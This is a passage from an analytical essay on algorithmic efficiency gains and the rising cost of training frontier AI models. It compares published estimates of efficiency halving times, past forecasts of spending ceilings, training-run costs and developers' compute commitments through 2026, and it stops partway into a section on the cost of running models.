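The product of compute and algorithmic efficiency is often called effective compute. If methods have become four times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ operations with the old methods. Any error in the compute figures carries over into the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

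### Retraining to AlexNet's score

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the first approach. OpenAI published it in May, two months before the MIT-led paper. AlexNet's first five guesses had included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first reached this score.

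Training a network takes less compute if it requires fewer passes through the data or less computation per pass. The table shows the networks that have held the efficiency record.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
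| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed only one eleventh as many passes. Over the seven years, the compute needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The exact gain depends on some minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size shrank during training, from sudden drops to a smooth decline. This often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. But they barely tuned those networks to reach a low score quickly, and further tuning could only have increased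 the gain.

Several changes contributed to the improvement. Batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range, cut the compute needed to match the Inception network by a factor of 14. Sparser connections probably reduced compute by at least a factor of four. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 2015 network, to a size better suited to matching AlexNet's score reduced it by a factor of 2.1. These reductions overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total.

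A harder target gave nearly the same rate. The compute needed to match ResNet-50 fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months. Progress was faster in the other cases:

- **Translation.** The Transformer matched GNMT, a Google system from the year before, with a ninth of the compute. The 61-fold gain over seq2seq took three years.
- **Go.** AlphaZero reached the level of AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute, about a year later.
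- **Dota 2.** OpenAI retrained its system for this video game within months, using a fifth of the compute.

The Go and Dota cases are poor evidence of the long-run rate of efficiency gains. In each, one laboratory improved its own recent system, and the compute used by a first version is often easy to reduce.

Gains from better methods can last for decades. Hernandez and Brown cite tests of commercial software for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation used in planning and scheduling. On fixed hardware, the software became about 500,000 times faster in about 20 years, while Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500. The head of a company that sells such software ran the tests, so the results may overstate the gains.

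### The trend that the projections left out

Thompson and colleagues used the other approach by adding a yearly trend to their ImageNet regression. They found that three years of better methods improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, methods become about 2.2 times as efficient each year, and the compute needed halves every 11 months. This is faster than the rate Hernandez and Brown had found, but the cost projections did not include any of this improvement.

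A 100,000-fold gap is five factors of ten, so better methods alone would close it in 15 years, by 2035. The calculation from the yearly fall in the error rate gave only nine years because it used the regression with an exponent of about 9, which implies a much smaller gap.

If computation also gets cheaper, so that a dollar buys ten times as many operations every six years, and methods improve tenfold every three, the cost of a fixed result falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. The gap then closes in ten years instead of 15. By 2025, the date in the magazine article, the $100 billion run would have cost about $320 million. A large technology company could have paid that, but probably would not have done so for a better ImageNet score.

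Thompson and colleagues cited Hernandez and Brown when they warned that better methods might mostly help models that trail the state of the art. By 2019 the best networks had been far ahead of AlexNet for years, and reaching an old score with less compute does not necessarily help anyone set a new record.

Hernandez and Brown drew the opposite conclusion from the same limitation. They thought the 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image classification. When a system does something for the first time, its design may already have reduced the compute required from an impossible amount to a merely large one. A retraining study can't measure this gain because no older system reached the target. For example, they suggested that simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari games, to play Go could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo.

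The argument is plausible, but the factor of 1,000 is a guess. Meta Pseudo Labels is a better-documented case. It set an ImageNet record mainly through a better training method, so at least some improvements did apply at the frontier.

### Estimates from larger samples

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula based on scaling laws to published ImageNet results. The formula allowed better methods to reduce the need for either compute or data, and they found that most of the gain was in compute. The compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Better methods contributed about as much to progress on ImageNet as additional compute.

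*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predicted text from Wikipedia and newspapers. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Neil Thompson co-wrote the paper, which estimated faster progress than his 2020 paper had. It still found that additional compute had contributed more than better methods, because compute had grown so quickly.

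These measures of text prediction say little about how well a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that they could compare models that had taken different tests. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and b rises as methods improve. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

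A recent example of retraining to a fixed score is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a set level of loss as quickly as possible. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, reducing the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or about 6.5-fold a year. But the contest measures time, which also falls when code keeps the chips busier without reducing the number of operations. The contestants also optimise for one small model, though some of their ideas work on much larger ones. The training method Muon, introduced in the third record, was later used to train the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

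The next table applies each estimated rate to the 100,000-fold gap. It only shows how much the choice of rate matters, because progress in language models may not carry over to ImageNet.

| Study | What the estimate covers | Compute needed halves every | Years to gain 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | matching AlexNet | 16 months | 22 |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet error | 11 months | 15 |
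| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet error | 9 months | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | predicting text | 8 months | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | many benchmarks combined | about 5 months | 6 |

Within five years, a cost of $100 billion would fall to about $7 billion even at the slowest rate, and to about $13 million at the fastest.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these rates are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023, and could account for less than a factor of ten of the total gain, which the earlier work on language models implied was about 22,000-fold. Other innovations they found in the literature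 added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the gain unexplained.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, which dominated language modelling before the Transformer, at several scales. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating this to larger runs and adding estimates from the literature, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 7,000-fold. Most of it came from the switch to Transformers. The other change whose benefit grew substantially with scale was the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022.

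The formula for capability shows why such gains can become so large. A new method that raises b saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but one that raises k saves a larger proportion as scale increases. If k rises by 20%, the old method needs compute proportional to F^1.2 to match a new model trained with F operations, so the saving grows as F^0.2 and is ten times as large for a run with 100,000 times as much compute.

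Ho and colleagues considered in 2024 whether algorithmic progress had changed the scaling exponents, and concluded that this hardly mattered. When they let the exponents vary over time, the estimated changes were very small. A version of their model in which this was the only kind of progress predicted new data about as poorly as one with no progress at all. But newer methods and larger runs tend to appear together in published results, so a regression can easily attribute the gains from one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues varied design and scale separately, which makes their evidence on this point stronger. Its main weakness is the extrapolation from small experiments to very large runs.

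Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers who kept up with the largest training runs, while developers of small models saw progress much closer to the pace of hardware improvement. If they are right, better methods help the frontier more than Thompson and colleagues suspected in 2020, and a university group with a fixed budget would not get the full benefit of the published rates of algorithmic progress.

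The result also weakens one reply to the forecasts, that developers would keep improving their models through better methods even if spending reached a ceiling. If many methods help only in larger runs, a ceiling on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

It is unclear how much progress would slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model in which better algorithms bring no benefit unless there is enough compute to exploit them.

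Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a much smaller effect. He asks how far AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips, but the same calculation applies to a fixed budget. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in the next. The better model would have taken 10²⁶ operations with the old methods, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had used the new methods but kept to 10²⁵ operations, it would have got a model that needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ with the old methods, a 2.5-fold gain.

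The difference is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models. A comparison that spans more growth in compute, like the one from 2012 to 2023, can exaggerate the gain at a fixed scale much more. Davidson's argument is therefore reassuring about a ceiling that lasts a year or two, but less so about a permanent one.

### Compute or methods at the frontier

Recent studies disagree about whether compute or algorithmic progress has contributed more to the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. It separated the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, and the advantages of particular companies and models on benchmark performance. Compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. The training compute of the top models had risen almost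 5,000-fold, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or 11-fold in mathematics.

Better methods mattered more for small models. Among the smaller, efficient models in the study, performance rose slightly, from 16.6% to 18.0%, while training compute fell. This fits the 2020 suspicion that methods help most behind the frontier. It need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. A method can save more compute in a large run than in a small one and still account for little of the frontier's progress if developers are increasing compute even faster.

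Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the previous few years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with fewer.

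Those Claude models were more capable than Grok 4, from 2025, with under a fifth of its compute, which is strong evidence that better methods work at the frontier. The comparison is imperfect because the Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. The Claude figures do include the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (the main pass through the data), according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*.

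Several differences help to explain why Kaplan and the study of 809 models reached such different conclusions:

- **Unreliable compute figures.** Outsiders have to estimate the compute behind most closed models. If they guess too high, as McCandlish says they often did for Claude, a regression gives compute credit that belongs to better methods.
- **The starting point.** A 5,000-fold rise in about three years is roughly 17-fold a year, over three times Epoch AI's rate for frontier models. The study's early top models were therefore probably well below the largest of their time. With fivefold annual growth, compute would have risen 125-fold. Compared with a shared gain of 7.5-fold, that would give compute about 70% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.
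- **One company or the whole field.** Kaplan was describing progress at Anthropic. McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An advantage of this kind would not show up as shared progress.

Kaplan has far better data on Anthropic than any outside researcher, but he did not publish the compute used for each model, so nobody else can calculate the split. His conclusion is credible for recent Claude models and should not be extended to the whole period since 2012.

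### What the loss data add

Anthropic and OpenAI published the pretraining losses of their models in late 2026. OpenAI measured how well its models predicted code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

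Loss depends on both compute and methods, so the faster fall could come from either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, some of the progress made during the earlier, slower trend only showed up in the later, faster one, and the pace of research need not have suddenly increased. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

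Loss also does not measure improvements made after pretraining. The figures below come from Kaplan's post, as reported by 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their loss values are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
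| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. A study based on benchmarks would include this improvement, nearly all of which would be missed by a study based on loss. This may be one reason the sixfold estimate for many benchmarks is higher than the earlier estimate for predicting text. But o1 and o3 also do more computation for each answer. If a study counts only training compute, it treats the benefit of that extra computation as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

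The rate at which loss falls increased sevenfold in 2026, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The sevenfold increase therefore does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast, or that methods are improving at seven times the previous rate.

### The compute needed to find better methods

Thompson and colleagues also worried in 2020 that finding better methods might itself take a lot of compute. EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the AlexNet comparison, came partly from an automated search that trained many candidate designs. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run and acknowledged that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in that run and the total used in development.

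The doubt has held up well. Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers need large experiments to discover methods whose advantage appears only at large scale. Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心, he says developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning.

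Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research depends on compute:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The model counts work done by AI systems as labour. With the same labour, halving the compute for experiments would slow progress by about 27%, and increasing it tenfold would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents behind these figures are assumed rather than measured. Tadepalli applies the model to METR's estimate that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. He argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half.

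A developer can spend less on the final training run and more on the research that made it cheap. If Anthropic needs only 10²⁶ operations to train a leading model, it has avoided the enormous training runs projected in 2020 but not necessarily reduced its total spending on compute.

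## How much developers could spend and did spend

Pesenti ruled out nine-figure experiments without explaining where the limit came from. Two other forecasts state their assumptions about costs and budgets, so readers can check each step.

### Carey's calculation

In July 2018 Carey asked how long the growth in compute that OpenAI had reported could last before nobody could afford it. He needed the cost of the largest existing experiment, the rate at which costs were rising, and the most anyone would pay.

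Carey used AlphaGo Zero as the starting point and estimated its cost in two ways. DeepMind had reportedly spent $35 million on the hardware, but other projects also used it, so AlphaGo Zero's share might be $10–30 million. For the second estimate, he started from the $35 million that the final run would have cost at public rental prices. He assumed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that and arrived at $3–10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He settled on $10 million.

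The compute used by the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of an operation fell tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one. Carey concluded that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His formula contains a small slip, because he subtracted the wrong quantities. The correct calculation, in factors of ten per year, is

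1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 12 = 0.95, or tenfold every 1.05 years

1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ 4 = 0.78, or tenfold every 1.3 years

The correction brings his dates forward by a few months:

| Who pays | Most they would spend on one experiment | Basis | Carey's result | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | $20 billion | yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |

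If specialised chips made computation another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey's overall range was therefore 3.5 to 10 years, with the trend ending in 2028 at the latest. He described these figures as upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner, for example if AI research proved less useful than people expected.

Carey was right about the growth rate. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that the trend would continue for five more years on proven hardware, and Carey rightly called this a bold prediction. But budgets did not end the trend. GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, when Carey's ceiling on what a company could spend was still some 4,000 times higher.

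Nobody is known to have spent $20 billion on a single training run, the lower of Carey's two ceilings, so both remain untested. A company that spent that much on his schedule would have bought about 10²⁷ operations. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took half as many and cost something like $500 million. Because compute grew more slowly than the trend, chips had time to get cheaper, and developers carried out very large runs for far less than Carey's ceilings.

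### Lohn and Musser's three limits

Lohn and Musser (2022) worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Their paper, *AI and Compute*, took its title from OpenAI's post and extended the post's trend of doubling every 3.4 months. It considered cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of using many chips at once.

They deliberately chose a low price, Google's rental rate for TPUs running at full speed all the time. This gave $1.65 million for GPT-3, although they thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the truth. They then compared the cost of the largest run on the trend with some famous projects:

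| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

Cheaper chips would only slightly delay when the cost passes US GDP. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, that would happen in November 2026 instead of June. If it bought twice as much every two years, it would happen in May 2027. Each halving of the price offsets only one doubling of compute, which takes 3.4 months on this trend.

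Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and kept them for three years. By the end of 2025, a single model that followed the trend would need all of these chips for three years. Even ten times as many chips would have delayed this point by only a year. Lohn and Musser warned that 35 million was probably too high, because they had assumed that data centres' share of Nvidia's chips matched their share of its revenue.

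Their stock of 105 million chips could do about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the world actually had the equivalent of 16 million working H100s at the end of 2025. If those chips did useful work 40% of the time, they could do about 6 × 10²¹ operations per second, roughly a third as many. Together, they could have repeated Grok 4's training in less than a day. The global chip supply was therefore far from limiting a single training run, although it was tight enough in 2026 to push up rental prices.

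Large models posed an engineering problem because they no longer fitted on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model from Nvidia and Microsoft with 530 billion parameters, needed 280 GPUs to hold each copy. Those GPUs had to exchange results constantly, and Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Some experts they cited doubted that developers could split up the work much further. But developers went from training Megatron-Turing on 4,480 GPUs to using about 100,000 for the largest runs of 2024.

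Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already. They had good evidence, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. Their prediction was right. By October 2024, staying on the trend would have required a $450 billion training run, and the largest actual runs cost about a thousandth of that.

They set no ceiling of their own. They estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $200 million, and that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which a government could easily afford. The smaller estimate was quite good, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. They said progress would not "grind to a halt", but they advised policymakers to shift attention from computing power to talent because they expected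 future progress to come much more from efficiency than from large increases in compute. Efficiency did improve a lot, but training compute also kept growing about fivefold a year.

### What training runs have cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, and outside estimates depend heavily on the method. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) mainly used the purchase price of the hardware. For each run, they added the value the chips lost during training to the cost of electricity. The alternative is to multiply the hours of chip use by a rental price.

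The following table combines published estimates with calculations from the chips or operations used. The rows for 2024 and later are calculations.

| Training run | Operations | Cost from hardware value | Cost at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | | $1.65–4.6 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | 5 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $191 million |
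| A run on 100,000 H100s (2024) | 3 × 10²⁶ | about $330 million | about $510 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | | about $530 million |
| Most Claude models (2026) | under 10²⁶ | | under $105 million |

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gives the operations and chip numbers for the 2024 run and describes GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 as runs of about this size. It estimates that a system with 100,000 H100s costs $4–5 billion to build. A run of three and a half months uses about 7% of the system's four-year life, or about $330 million of the building cost. The rental figure assumes $2 per chip per hour, while the last two rows use MIT FutureTech's rate of $1.50.

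The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of two for GPT-4 and more than six for Gemini Ultra. The gap is larger for Gemini because Google pays far less for its own TPUs than its customers pay to rent them. For a developer that rents its chips, the rental estimate is closer to what it actually spends.

The method also affects when a run first passed $100 million. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train, but he did not explain what he was counting, and both outside estimates are lower. Gemini Ultra passed $100 million later that year at rental prices but not by hardware value. The largest runs of 2024 passed it on either method, so developers had exceeded Pesenti's ceiling within five years at most.

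Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models, measured by hardware value, had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The rise from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $530 million for Grok 4 works out to about 2.6-fold a year, slower than the 3.5-fold Epoch AI gives for recent years. All three rates are much lower than the roughly tenfold annual growth that Carey and CSET extrapolated.

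### The final run and the research behind it

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. It said this total excluded earlier research and trial runs, but many news reports treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model.

Final training runs can be a small part of total development spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on experiments. Cottier and colleagues found that staff were also among the largest expenses in developing GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars for each model, while energy made up 2–6% of the cost.

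Anthropic's filings for its 2026 stock-market listing show a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so research and development took at least about $4.5 billion.

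Kaplan said that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would mean that each of those training runs cost no more than about $105 million. Anthropic's research compute for half a year would have been enough for more than 40 runs of that size. Vladimir Nesov noted that Fable and Mythos may have used more operations. Even a run ten times as large, however, would have taken less than a quarter of that research compute.

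A ceiling on the cost of "an experiment" therefore means little unless the forecaster says what counts as one. Many Claude training runs might have stayed within Pesenti's limit, though a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million at October 2026 rental prices. The research that made such efficient runs possible probably cost far more, because Anthropic was spending billions on research compute at the time.

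If developers keep shifting compute from final training runs to research, the $1 billion run that Cottier and colleagues projected for 2027 might happen later or not at all.

### Contracts, chips and data centres

Anthropic's compute bill kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute contracts alone. The company said these cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By early November it had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An earlier draft of its IPO filing had shown a compute bill of $518 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), although the two totals may not cover the same kinds of contract.

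The $895.4 billion is more than four times Carey's ceiling for the US government, but that ceiling is for one experiment. The $895.4 billion covers about two decades of research and serving customers, an average of some $45 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) puts the payments already scheduled at $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, excluding some leases and later commitments. It also counts $213.8 billion as conditional or terminable, for example because a supplier still has to finance or build the facilities.

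Carey based his ceiling on what a company could spend on research budgets of about $20 billion at Amazon and Google. Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, already has compute worth more than twice that amount scheduled for 2028. Carey's assumption was reasonable at the time but went out of date within a decade.

Chip sales show the same growth in spending. Nvidia's annual sales to data centres rose from about $3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2020 to about $115 billion in the one ending in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, another supplier, shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. These chips had twice the total computing power of those shipped the quarter before.

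The largest data centres have grown more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will eventually have to train for longer, use a larger share of each site, or connect several sites. They have some room to take a larger share of the world's chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI computing power in 2025.

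### The present case for a limit

The simplest current argument for a limit, from MIT FutureTech, is that spending on frontier training would exceed the world's entire output by 2040 if it kept growing at its present rate. From about $500 million in 2025, spending would reach a world output of $130 trillion around 2039 if it grew 2.4-fold a year, and around 2035 if it grew 3.5-fold a year.

Like Carey's calculation and Lohn and Musser's, this proves that a growth rate must end without showing when it will. MIT FutureTech does add a condition that the 2020 paper from the same group lacked. The post, based on a talk by Neil Thompson, argues that spending can keep rising for as long as better models bring in enough money. It considers three possibilities:

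- Developers may need only a few more tenfold increases in spending to build AI that transforms the economy, which would then pay for itself.
- Useful but less dramatic gains may keep investment growing at a slower rate, in line with revenue.
- Larger models may not earn back their cost, in which case developers would have to wait decades for cheaper hardware.

*Slowdown After 2028* gives dates. It follows the cost of building the largest training systems, rather than the cost of a single run on them:

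| Year | System | Cost to build | Largest run it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | projected | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | projected | $770 billion | |

The 2026 system already costs more than Carey's $20 billion, although a run of three and a half months would use up less than $2 billion of its value. According to the post, $140 billion is borderline plausible for 2028, but $770 billion "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute can increase only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years, until around 2050.

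The $140 billion looks more affordable now than it did when the post appeared in 2025. Spread over five years, it is $28 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic alone has scheduled for 2028. The $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year over the same period, and no developer has announced compute spending on that scale.

Readers of the post challenged its estimate of the slowdown. One thought that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear by 2030, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. The post's author replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because it could happen only once. Another reader estimated growth from the supply of chips, assuming that production would rise 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year and take about 17 years to grow 2,000-fold. Both readers still expected a slowdown.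 The first added that progress would slow two or three years after compute growth did, since developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and would keep finding better methods for a while.

Text may run out as well. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the most compute-efficient model design would need 400 trillion tokens for a training run on the 2026 system and 1,400 trillion on the 2028 system. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained an estimated 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can reuse a text about five times with little loss, but after about 15 times, further reuse helps little. A developer that could afford a $140 billion system might therefore have to use much of its compute for something other than predicting text.

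Given these arguments, growth in training compute will quite likely slow around 2030 if AI revenue disappoints. The arguments are weaker evidence that models will stop improving, because some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 without record amounts of compute.

By late 2026, investors were also asking whether the spending would pay off. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing power, had fallen by more than 30% in October as investors compared infrastructure spending with revenue. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its compute even if its customers leave. Williams (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover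 what it had promised to spend.

However, Anthropic was not short of money. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about three times the $45.8 billion that Cape Fear Advisors expected it to pay under longer-term compute commitments in the following year.

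Anthropic then raised more money from investors through a public offering. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70–78 each. The Associated Press reported that the final offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion.

If funding becomes scarce, developers will probably cut short-term contracts first. Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end them.

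## The cost of running models

The 2020 projections included the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it afterwards. This hardly mattered for an image classifier, because sorting one photograph costs next to nothing, but it matters much more for a product that people use every day. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and one cent per answer. If a billion people each ask one question a day, the answers cost $10 million a day, and their total cost exceeds the training cost after 50 days. Adding users lowers the training cost per user but doesn't reduce the running cost per answer.

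### Buying performance with each answer

Including use, the cost of a language model is

training cost + number of answers × tokens per answer × price per token

The price per token depends mainly on the number of parameters, since a larger model does more arithmetic for each token. The number of tokens per answer became important in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and users pay for those tokens too.

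Developers and users could now get better performance on individual answers by paying for more computation. In a chart OpenAI published when it announced o1, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from about 20% to about 80%.

Much of the progress since then has come from reasoning models. Epoch AI found that after these models appeared, the best score on its combined capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

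### The falling price of a fixed score

Once a model has reached a certain score, cheaper models soon match it. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per million tokens at which a buyer could get a given score. These are some of its cases, with MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

| Score to match | Original price | Later price | Fall |
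|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on MMLU | $60 (November 2021) | $0.07, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (October 2024) | about 860-fold in 35 months |
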